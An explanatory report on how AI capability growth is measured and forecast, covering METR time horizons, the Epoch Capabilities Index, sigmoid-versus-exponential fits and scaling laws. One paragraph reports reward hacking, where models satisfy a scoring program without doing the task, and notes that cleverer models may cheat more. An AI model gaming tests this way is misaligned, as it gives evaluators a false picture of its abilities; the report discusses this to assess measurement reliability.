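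The rise is enormous, but its exact speed is less certain. METR found a doubling about every 196 days since 2019 on both the old and the new suite, though it had to reuse the old estimates for models before 2023. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, which is equivalent to growing 4.6 times and 6.9 times a year. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new. The models were the same, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. As a result, GPT-4's estimate fell by a third or more, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

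The estimates for the newest models are also the least certain. To place a model, METR needs some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show the limit of its abilities. The interval around its estimate spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

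By then, METR's own suite was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. In January, METR had more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It already described the larger suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report (2026). In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although a time horizon can keep rising without limit, any given set of tasks can measure it only up to a point, and this set reached that point in less than four months.

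Marcus replied that the suite had reached its limit only for measuring horizons at 50% success and could still measure much longer ones at 80%. That seems right, since Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range METR could measure. The 80% horizon is therefore the better guide to growth in the first half of 2026.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published results from a new suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of publicly available models on work that could help automate AI research. METR added tasks much longer than any in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

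*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from The Information, a technology news service. According to these figures, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Both press accounts give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart, which would make the pace look almost constant, but the figure METR published with that chart in 2025 was seven months.

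The new doubling time fits the earlier estimates fairly well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about elevenfold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling every 3.7 months. The average doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 4.9 months. However, this comparison mixes two suites and depends heavily on the estimate for Astra. If Astra's true horizon were 25 hours, the recent doubling time would be 4.6 months and most of the speed-up would disappear, but the horizon would still be more than 400 times GPT-4's three and a half minutes.

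METR also gave the models tasks that need judgement. In one, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. A design may meet a minimum standard and still be one that METR wouldn't use, but the press accounts don't resolve the discrepancy.

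If the ratings are right, the models have improved at this kind of work too. It is impossible to say how fast, because a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The evidence for fast and steady growth therefore comes almost entirely from tasks with checkable answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

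The other long series joins benchmarks together. Suppose that two classes take different exams, and a few pupils take both. If those pupils get 80% on one exam and 40% on the other, the second exam is harder, and a teacher can then compare the two classes even though most pupils took only one exam. Ho and colleagues do this with AI models. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows another S-shaped curve:

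score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_*m* is the capability of model *m*, *D*_*b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_*b* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would have too few links to the rest of the data.

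The formula also shows how saturation happens. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. A model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 88%, one with 3 scores 98%, and one with 3.5 scores 99.8%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 38 points to 10 and then to less than 2. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think progress was ending. On a harder benchmark, the step from 3 to 3.5 could produce the biggest gain in score.

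Very hard new benchmarks cause the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little evidence of how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Someone could add ten to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and the fit to the data would be equally good. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the version it keeps up to date, uses a different scaling with larger numbers. A model with an index of 160 is therefore not "a third more capable" than one with 120, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten.

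Differences between scores are easier to interpret. In the original units, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, with OpenAI's o1-mini about halfway between them at 2.16. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for heat. If he is right, a straight line on the index doesn't prove that AI is improving at a constant rate, and a bend doesn't prove that it has accelerated. The line does show that new models keep beating earlier ones across many tests, including tests that were very hard for earlier models.

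A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern.

To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. The two matched well (*R*² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the best conversion was:

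time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C*_*m* − 4.58)

This conversion gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, between METR's estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. The best models' capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the converted time horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 each year, doubling roughly every four months.

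Newer data show a similar or slightly faster pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. But the rule comes from models that METR tested, and both measures are weighted toward programming, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

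Anthropic's own version of the index gives the strongest sign of acceleration, the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This evidence depends heavily on unreleased models, which only a few outsiders have seen. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone can be described as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. That description no longer fits once the internal models are included. The 
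choice of starting point also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster.

### A measure without marked tasks

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to write tasks, time people or decide what counts as success.

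OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models, and Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it improved unevenly. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity, but there is a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about six hours for GPT-5.2, so most of the progress on that measure up to GPT-5.2 came while perplexity hardly changed.

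The likely explanation is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into pieces differently, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. So this series doesn't refute the others, but it suggests that the smooth rise on METR's chart combines several kinds of progress that came at different times.

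### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

An error that lengthened all of METR's human times by the same factor would affect estimates of what models can do now much more than estimates of how fast they are improving. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would be too, and GPT-6 Astra's corrected horizon would be twenty hours instead of forty. The doubling time would stay the same, because the correction would halve every horizon. Models would reach any given horizon one doubling later than forecast, or about four months.

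Several common criticisms of METR's time horizons are mainly about how long the horizons are, rather than how fast they are growing. METR says its human times are probably too long for ordinary work, because the people it hires know much less about a project than the project's regular staff do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. He also quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: no other people or agents are involved, resources such as money or computing time are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That is a fair objection to reading a forty-hour horizon as forty hours of a normal job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports that the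 company's agents completed just 46% of its staff's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. But Witkin's criticisms don't explain why each generation of models does so much better than the last on the same tasks.

Time horizons also vary between fields. METR's notes on the limitations of time horizons (2026) report that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for that kind of work also double every four months, they are about two years behind. METR did find similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. In some cases, though, length may be the wrong measure. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict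 whether a model would succeed, and METR's notes don't explain why.

The guessed human times could distort the measured rate of growth if their errors affect weak and strong models differently. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five, and only the strongest models can do such tasks. If the guesses were double the true times, while the times for short tasks were accurate, the newest horizons would be too long and the old ones correct. The rise from GPT-4's three and a half minutes to Mythos Preview's sixteen hours is about eight doublings in three years, so removing one would only lengthen the doubling time from about four and a half months to just over five. But there were only about one and a half doublings from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and removing one would take away most of the apparent progress. Claims about several years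 of growth are therefore much more reliable than claims that growth sped up last winter.

The choice of tasks can also exaggerate the apparent rate of progress. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If the designers are good at guessing what models will learn next, the benchmark will contain too few tasks that stay difficult.

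Cheating would have a similar effect if stronger models were better at it. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this and has people review suspicious attempts, but clever tricks are harder to notice. Models may also have been trained on the test tasks. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only through providers that don't retain the data. But the topics are public, so a company could train its model on similar problems without meaning to cheat. If companies did more of this as the chart became famous, recent growth would look faster than it was.

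Faulty tasks can make the result too high or too low. In January METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks, some of them because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or cheating was too easy. Some revisions changed only the time listed for a human to complete the task. A task that is easy to cheat on raises the scores of models that exploit the flaw. An impossible task lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which would have failed anyway, so it makes progress look slower.

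*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes another argument that METR's method understates progress. It objects to requiring the same success rate at every task length, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A model that completes half of the month-long tasks may therefore be doing as well as the people it is compared with, or better. On this view, the chart should compare models with people at each length, and progress towards human performance would then look faster than METR's trend. How close models appear to human performance in such a comparison depends heavily on which people METR timed, as the author admits. The objection to using time horizons to measure distance from human ability is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the observation that horizons have grown.

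The hardest distortion to correct is benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a program can mark. These are also the tasks on which companies can most easily improve their models, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results, works best where a computer can check the answer at once. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other skills may not have seen the same speed-up. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, in which models had no outside tools, possibly because companies had not trained their models for that setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with, which was too little to rule out a change of pace.

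## When a past trend can be extended into the future

Anyone who extends the past rise in measured capability to 2028 assumes that trends of this kind usually continue for a while. The most systematic evidence for that assumption comes from other technologies.

### The record of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they used only the data available at an earlier date to forecast costs in the following years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

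Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*_*t* = *y*_(*t*−1) + μ + *n*_*t*

Here *y*_*t* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change, and *n*_*t* is a random shock. A constant negative drift means costs fall exponentially. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage pushes the cost 20% above its trend, the next forecast starts from the higher cost. A forecast from a straight line through all the data would instead have the cost return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts, especially over short periods.

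To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average change over the past *m* years. The expected squared error, in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, is:

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*), for *m* greater than 3

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster because an error in the drift pushes the forecast further off every year. The factor in front corrects for estimating the size of the fluctuations from a short record. With five yearly changes, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 1.5 times the typical yearly fluctuation one year ahead and 4.5 times five years ahead. With sixteen yearly changes, those figures fall to about 1.1 and 2.8.

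In more than 6,000 of these tests, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Errors shrank when they used longer records. Progress was slightly slower than predicted in long-range forecasts, but for forecasts up to eleven years ahead they couldn't distinguish this bias from chance.

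These results support extending a trend, provided that the forecast's range widens with time. They probably make the method look slightly more reliable than it is, since a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which costs would keep falling. Nuclear electricity, which Farmer and Lafond left out of the tests, became two or three times more expensive. Costs that fell faster also fluctuated more. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% in a typical year, but its yearly fluctuations were as large as the trend. The comparison with METR's time horizons is loose, because they have grown faster than any of these costs fell and they measure what a technology can do instead of what it costs.

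The formula still implies a useful rule of thumb that the two sources of error are equally large when a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the error from misjudging the slope is the larger of the two. The faster trend in time horizons began in 2024, so any forecast that extends it past 2029 depends mostly on having the slope right.

Basing a forecast on a cause of the trend may not make the forecast much more accurate. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that cost forecasts based on this law were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

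### One starting point and four projections

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice of curve. Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly the figure that press accounts gave for GPT-6 Astra. Growth could continue exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months or every seven. It could also follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that first rises like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling:

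*H*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *A* × e^(−*rt*))

*H* is the time horizon after *t* months, *L* is the ceiling, *r* sets the early growth rate, and *A* sets the starting point. Both sigmoids below use the growth rate of the faster exponential.

| Projection | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 131 hours | 15,200 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 403 hours | 4.2 million hours |
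| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 370 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 400 hours | 211 hours | 400 hours |

The faster exponential and the sigmoid with the higher ceiling differ by only 8% after one year, but by a factor of a thousand after five. The two exponentials differ by a factor of three after one year and about 270 after five. A one-year forecast therefore depends more on how fast horizons are growing than on whether a distant ceiling exists. Over five years, both matter so much that a single-number forecast is of very little use.

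The largest figure in the table is more than two thousand years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could pay people to attempt a task that long and time them, so the measure is meaningless at that length.

Forecasts for nearer milestones are easier to test. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, the trend implies that AI will succeed half the time at month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. A month of work is about 167 hours, just over two doublings from the 40-hour horizon METR estimated for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That growth would take seven months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one, so both rates reach month-long tasks in 2027. If models still can't do such tasks in 2028, either growth has slowed or Astra's horizon was shorter than METR thought.

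### Why early data can't locate the bend

Every exponential in the real world eventually ends, and people who doubt the forecasts often point this out. The difficulty is to say when. Long before a sigmoid bends, *A* × e^(−*rt*) is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly:

*H*(*t*) ≈ (*L*/*A*) × e^(*rt*)

This is an exponential that depends on *L* and *A* only through their ratio. Doubling both numbers leaves the early curve practically unchanged but doubles the ceiling. The curve bends when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, so the bend comes one doubling time later. Early data therefore fit a ceiling of 400 hours about as well as one of 4,000 or 400,000.

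The sigmoid's percentage shortfall from the exponential it resembled at first equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At three-tenths of the ceiling, for example, the horizon is 30% below the exponential. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from just under two hours to eight, so a 30% shortfall would be too small to detect from a single estimate. By the time the shortfall is 50%, the ceiling is only one doubling away.

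A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away, and the fact that a ceiling exists is no evidence that it is close.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses a different sigmoid, which relates one model's chance of success to the length of a task. That curve is not evidence about whether the next model will have a longer horizon.

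### The competing hypothesis

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the bend might already have happened. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The best fit had its bend on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found a bend far in the future.

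The two groups measured fit differently. METR works with logarithms, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, so missing a five-minute horizon by half adds about 6 to the total, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds nearly 190. The newest models therefore determine most of the curve's shape, and only three of the fifteen models came out after the supposed bend. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the sigmoid has an extra adjustable number and METR's curve was not fitted to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

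They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without being trained to reason at length, and "reasoning" is the improvement from that training. OpenAI introduced the first model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, the curve for base ability bends in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. When Ge and colleagues let both parts grow exponentially instead, the error was fourteen times as large.

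They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes the same argument under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

METR's later measurements are strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid bends at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the bend in Ge and colleagues' curve and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks they used, so the curve implies a ceiling below about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on those tasks was slightly higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but too uncertain to show that the ceiling had been passed. Claude Opus 4.6 later had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but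 raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it only to about seven hours.

The two-part model did better because it allowed for growth until mid-2026. Up to July, its forecast should have roughly matched METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Extended from GPT-5, that trend gives a horizon of about seven hours on the old tasks, or ten and a half on the new ones. Claude Mythos Preview had passed both by May, with a horizon of at least sixteen hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week in September doesn't look like a plateau. These results also show that METR's seven-month trend was too slow.

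Critics responded to the paper quickly. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models the day the paper appeared, and claimed that these had debunked it "in real time". METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 largely did debunk the paper, though the releases alone could not. People who expected rapid growth also underestimated it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that the software-engineering forecasts in a 14 January post already felt much too conservative a month later.

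Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off. Official forecasts repeatedly predicted that yearly solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling. These examples show that the mistake is common among serious forecasters, but not how common, because the essay picked them for being mistakes. Farmer and Lafond's tests are better evidence of how common it is, and their long-range errors were slightly biased in the opposite direction, towards predicting too much progress.

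### How successive sigmoids can add up to a steady rise

The essay in Astral Codex Ten also describes a trend that did end. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers, then turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step, so the record still stands.

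AI could show a steady rise for the same reason. Suppose each new training method multiplies time horizons by ten over one year and then contributes nothing more. If a new method starts working as soon as the last one is exhausted, horizons grow tenfold every year, and the line on a logarithmic chart looks nearly straight even though every method levels off. Growth would stop for a year if the next method came a year late, and it would continue more slowly if later methods only tripled the horizon.

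Ge and colleagues think, roughly, that AI first improved because companies made base models larger and gave them more data, and that when those gains slowed, reasoning became the main source of progress. On this view, continued growth would require another breakthrough as big as reasoning. They leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether one will come.

They also prove that if capability is the product of a fixed number of sigmoid components with evenly spaced bends, it keeps growing until the last bend, but the growth rate falls each time a component levels off. With four components, growth has slowed to about half its original rate by the second bend. On a logarithmic chart, the line would start to flatten well before the plateau.

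METR's trend line instead grew steeper in 2024. The simplified product in the theorem can't reproduce this change, because its growth rate can only fall. The two-part model can, because its reasoning factor stays at 1, and so has no effect, until reasoning models appear. The theorem therefore describes how growth would fade without new methods, while the 2024 data show that a new method can speed growth up.

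Without a good theory of when new methods arrive, the essay recommends Lindy's law as a default. On this rule, a trend that has already lasted *a* years has the following chance of lasting at least *s* more:

*a* / (*a* + *s*)

Someone who knows nothing special about a trend is probably not observing it just before it ends. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted about seven years. By this reasoning, it has a 2/9 chance (22%) of ending within the next two years, and the median forecast is that it will last another seven.

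The answer depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2024, when growth sped up, gives only about three years of history, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 40%. That change could be another acceleration, like the last one, rather than a slowdown. The author admits not knowing what the formula's statistical assumption means for AI. The rule is a reasonable reply to someone who is sure that progress will stop next year, but it can't support a confident prediction of when anything will happen.

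### Testing extrapolation on AI itself

Ho and colleagues tested their own index of capability in much the same way that Farmer and Lafond had tested other technologies. They drew a straight line through the best models' scores up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with the scores from the following year. Progress was slightly faster than the line predicted. They think this was probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which set every new record after that date.

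They had deliberately chosen the worst moment for such a forecast, just before a new method appeared, and the straight line still came close. That is encouraging for one-year forecasts, but it is a single test, and the meaning of "slightly" depends on the scale. An error of 0.1 units on their index is about a fifth of a year's progress, but by their conversion formula it changes the time horizon by 45%.

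They extended the line from October 2025 and got a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula turns 4.4 into roughly 1,900 hours, so they seem to mean calendar weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. The interval would then be about 440 to 5,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach about 480 hours by October 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and 4,900 if it doubles every 3.6. This range is almost as wide as the earlier one, even though it uses newer data.

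They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. A slowdown in the growth of training compute could make the forecast too high, and AI that helps with research could make it too low.

Epoch AI also tested extrapolation when it studied whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series, checked their predictions against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly judged the curves on their accuracy up to six months ahead. On the three measures that had accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for earlier ones gave the best predictions. Several curves that kept accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

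The candidates included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, but no curve with a ceiling, so the comparison is not evidence against a sigmoid. It also shows the limits of short tests, since curves that perform almost equally well six months ahead can give completely different forecasts for 2030.

### "5,000 times more capable"

Even a correct extrapolation can lead to a wrong claim. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's 80% time horizon to 2030, assuming it doubles about every seven months. The paper concluded that AI would by then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

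The arithmetic is correct. A 5,000-fold increase takes a little more than twelve doublings, or about seven years, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. But the increase is in the length of the tasks, and capability doesn't grow in proportion to that. An architect who can spend three months designing a house isn't 500 times more capable than a student who can spend an hour on a drawing.

Lewis's objection that capability has no scale with equal steps applies here too, and a claim of "5,000 times" also needs a true zero. Task length has both, so one task can take twice as long as another, but nobody has shown that capability is proportional to time. Lewis points out that assuming it is leads to the odd conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over nothing at all, because Opus 4.5's horizon was under five and a half hours and Opus 4.6's was more than six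 hours longer.

The same forecast looks much less dramatic on other scales. On the index built by Ho and colleagues, a 5,000-fold increase in time horizon is about 2.3 units, a little over twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither figure measures which jobs such a system could do, and O'Neill and colleagues note that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Their extrapolation supports the claim that AI in 2030 could complete test tasks 5,000 times as long as GPT-4 could, with the same success rate.

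The argument about sigmoids also depends on scale, because changing the scale of the vertical axis can move a curve's bend or remove it. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve that bends in June 2025 when the axis shows hours, but on a logarithmic axis its slope declines from the start and it has no such turning point. A ceiling remains on any scale, so asking whether new models still beat old ones on hard tasks is more useful than asking whether the curve has passed its bend.

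### Models as schoolchildren

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI able to do any remote worker's job might be only a few years away. His best-known chart shows computing power, adjusted for better methods, rising along a nearly straight line. On a second axis, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schoolchild and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and he places an automated AI researcher further up the line.

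*Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a Vox article reprinted by Portside, calls the right-hand axis "completely invented". GPT-3 was much better than elementary schoolchildren at most academic tasks and much worse at learning a new skill from a few examples, so no school year describes it. School years also make the next step look inevitable. Children who finish high school often go on to university and then to a job, but the computing power used to train software is no reason to expect it to follow the same path.

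Where to place the automated researcher is a bigger problem. The chart puts it six orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or at a million times as much adjusted computing power, and the journalist asks why it shouldn't be five, seven or ten. If the line rises by one order of magnitude a year, moving the milestone from six to ten delays its predicted date by four years, even though the data are the same.

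This doesn't show that the date is too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, replied to Aschenbrenner that AGI by 2027 was plausible because "we are too ignorant to rule it out". Nobody knew how far up the axis human-level research lay, so it could have been closer than it appeared on the chart.

A forecaster could turn the chart into a proper forecast by expressing that ignorance as probabilities. For example, if the milestone is equally likely to lie five, six, seven, eight, nine or ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and the line keeps rising by one order a year, then the possible dates span five years and the automated researcher has a one-in-three chance of arriving by the date on the chart.

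## What drives the improvement and what could stop it

The line on Aschenbrenner's chart goes up only as long as companies keep adding computing power or finding better ways to use it. The argument's third premise is that companies are still doing both. How long they can continue depends first on how much a model improves with more computing power.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A general-purpose model first learns to predict text. Researchers call its average error at this the loss, and they have found that the loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. They call this regularity a scaling law. A common form of it is:

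*L*(*C*) = *E* + (*k*/*C*)^α

*L* is the loss of a model trained with compute *C*. *E* is the irreducible error, which even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always guess what a novelist will name a character. The rest of the loss is the reducible error. The constant *k* sets its scale, and α describes how fast it shrinks as *C* grows.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, using a formula without *E*, put α at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then removes only about a tenth of the error (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Two years later researchers at DeepMind fitted a curve that did include *E*, which implies an α of about 0.15. On that curve ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. Both curves have diminishing returns, so a company that wants steady gains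 has to keep multiplying its inputs.

This gives skeptics a strong objection. Suppose a training run costs $100 million. The next improvement of the same proportion costs $1 billion, and the ones after that cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. At some point nobody will pay, and progress will slow even though the scaling law still holds.

One reply is that small reductions in loss have come with large new abilities before. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, only 8% lower. Both models could hold a fluent conversation, but GPT-4 could also make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Nobody can predict which abilities the next reduction will bring, though, so it could bring less than the last.

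A simple model shows the limits of this reply. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model fails at each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^*n*, which is one half when *n* is about 0.69/ε. With a 1% error rate, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If the error rate falls by a tenth, to 0.9%, that length rises to 77 steps, or about 11% more. METR's time horizons have lately been growing about tenfold a year. Larger training runs can't explain that by themselves, unless errors on the steps that matter fall much faster than the average loss. So the objection is strong against any forecast that relies only on more compute. To answer it, forecasters have to show that other inputs are multiplying too.

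### Chips, electricity and money

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. It also judged that by 2030 a company could train a model with about ten thousand times GPT-4's compute. Electric power was the tightest limit it examined, followed by the supply of chips. Ten-thousandfold growth from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2030 is about 3.7 times a year, so even this fairly optimistic estimate implies slightly slower growth than before.

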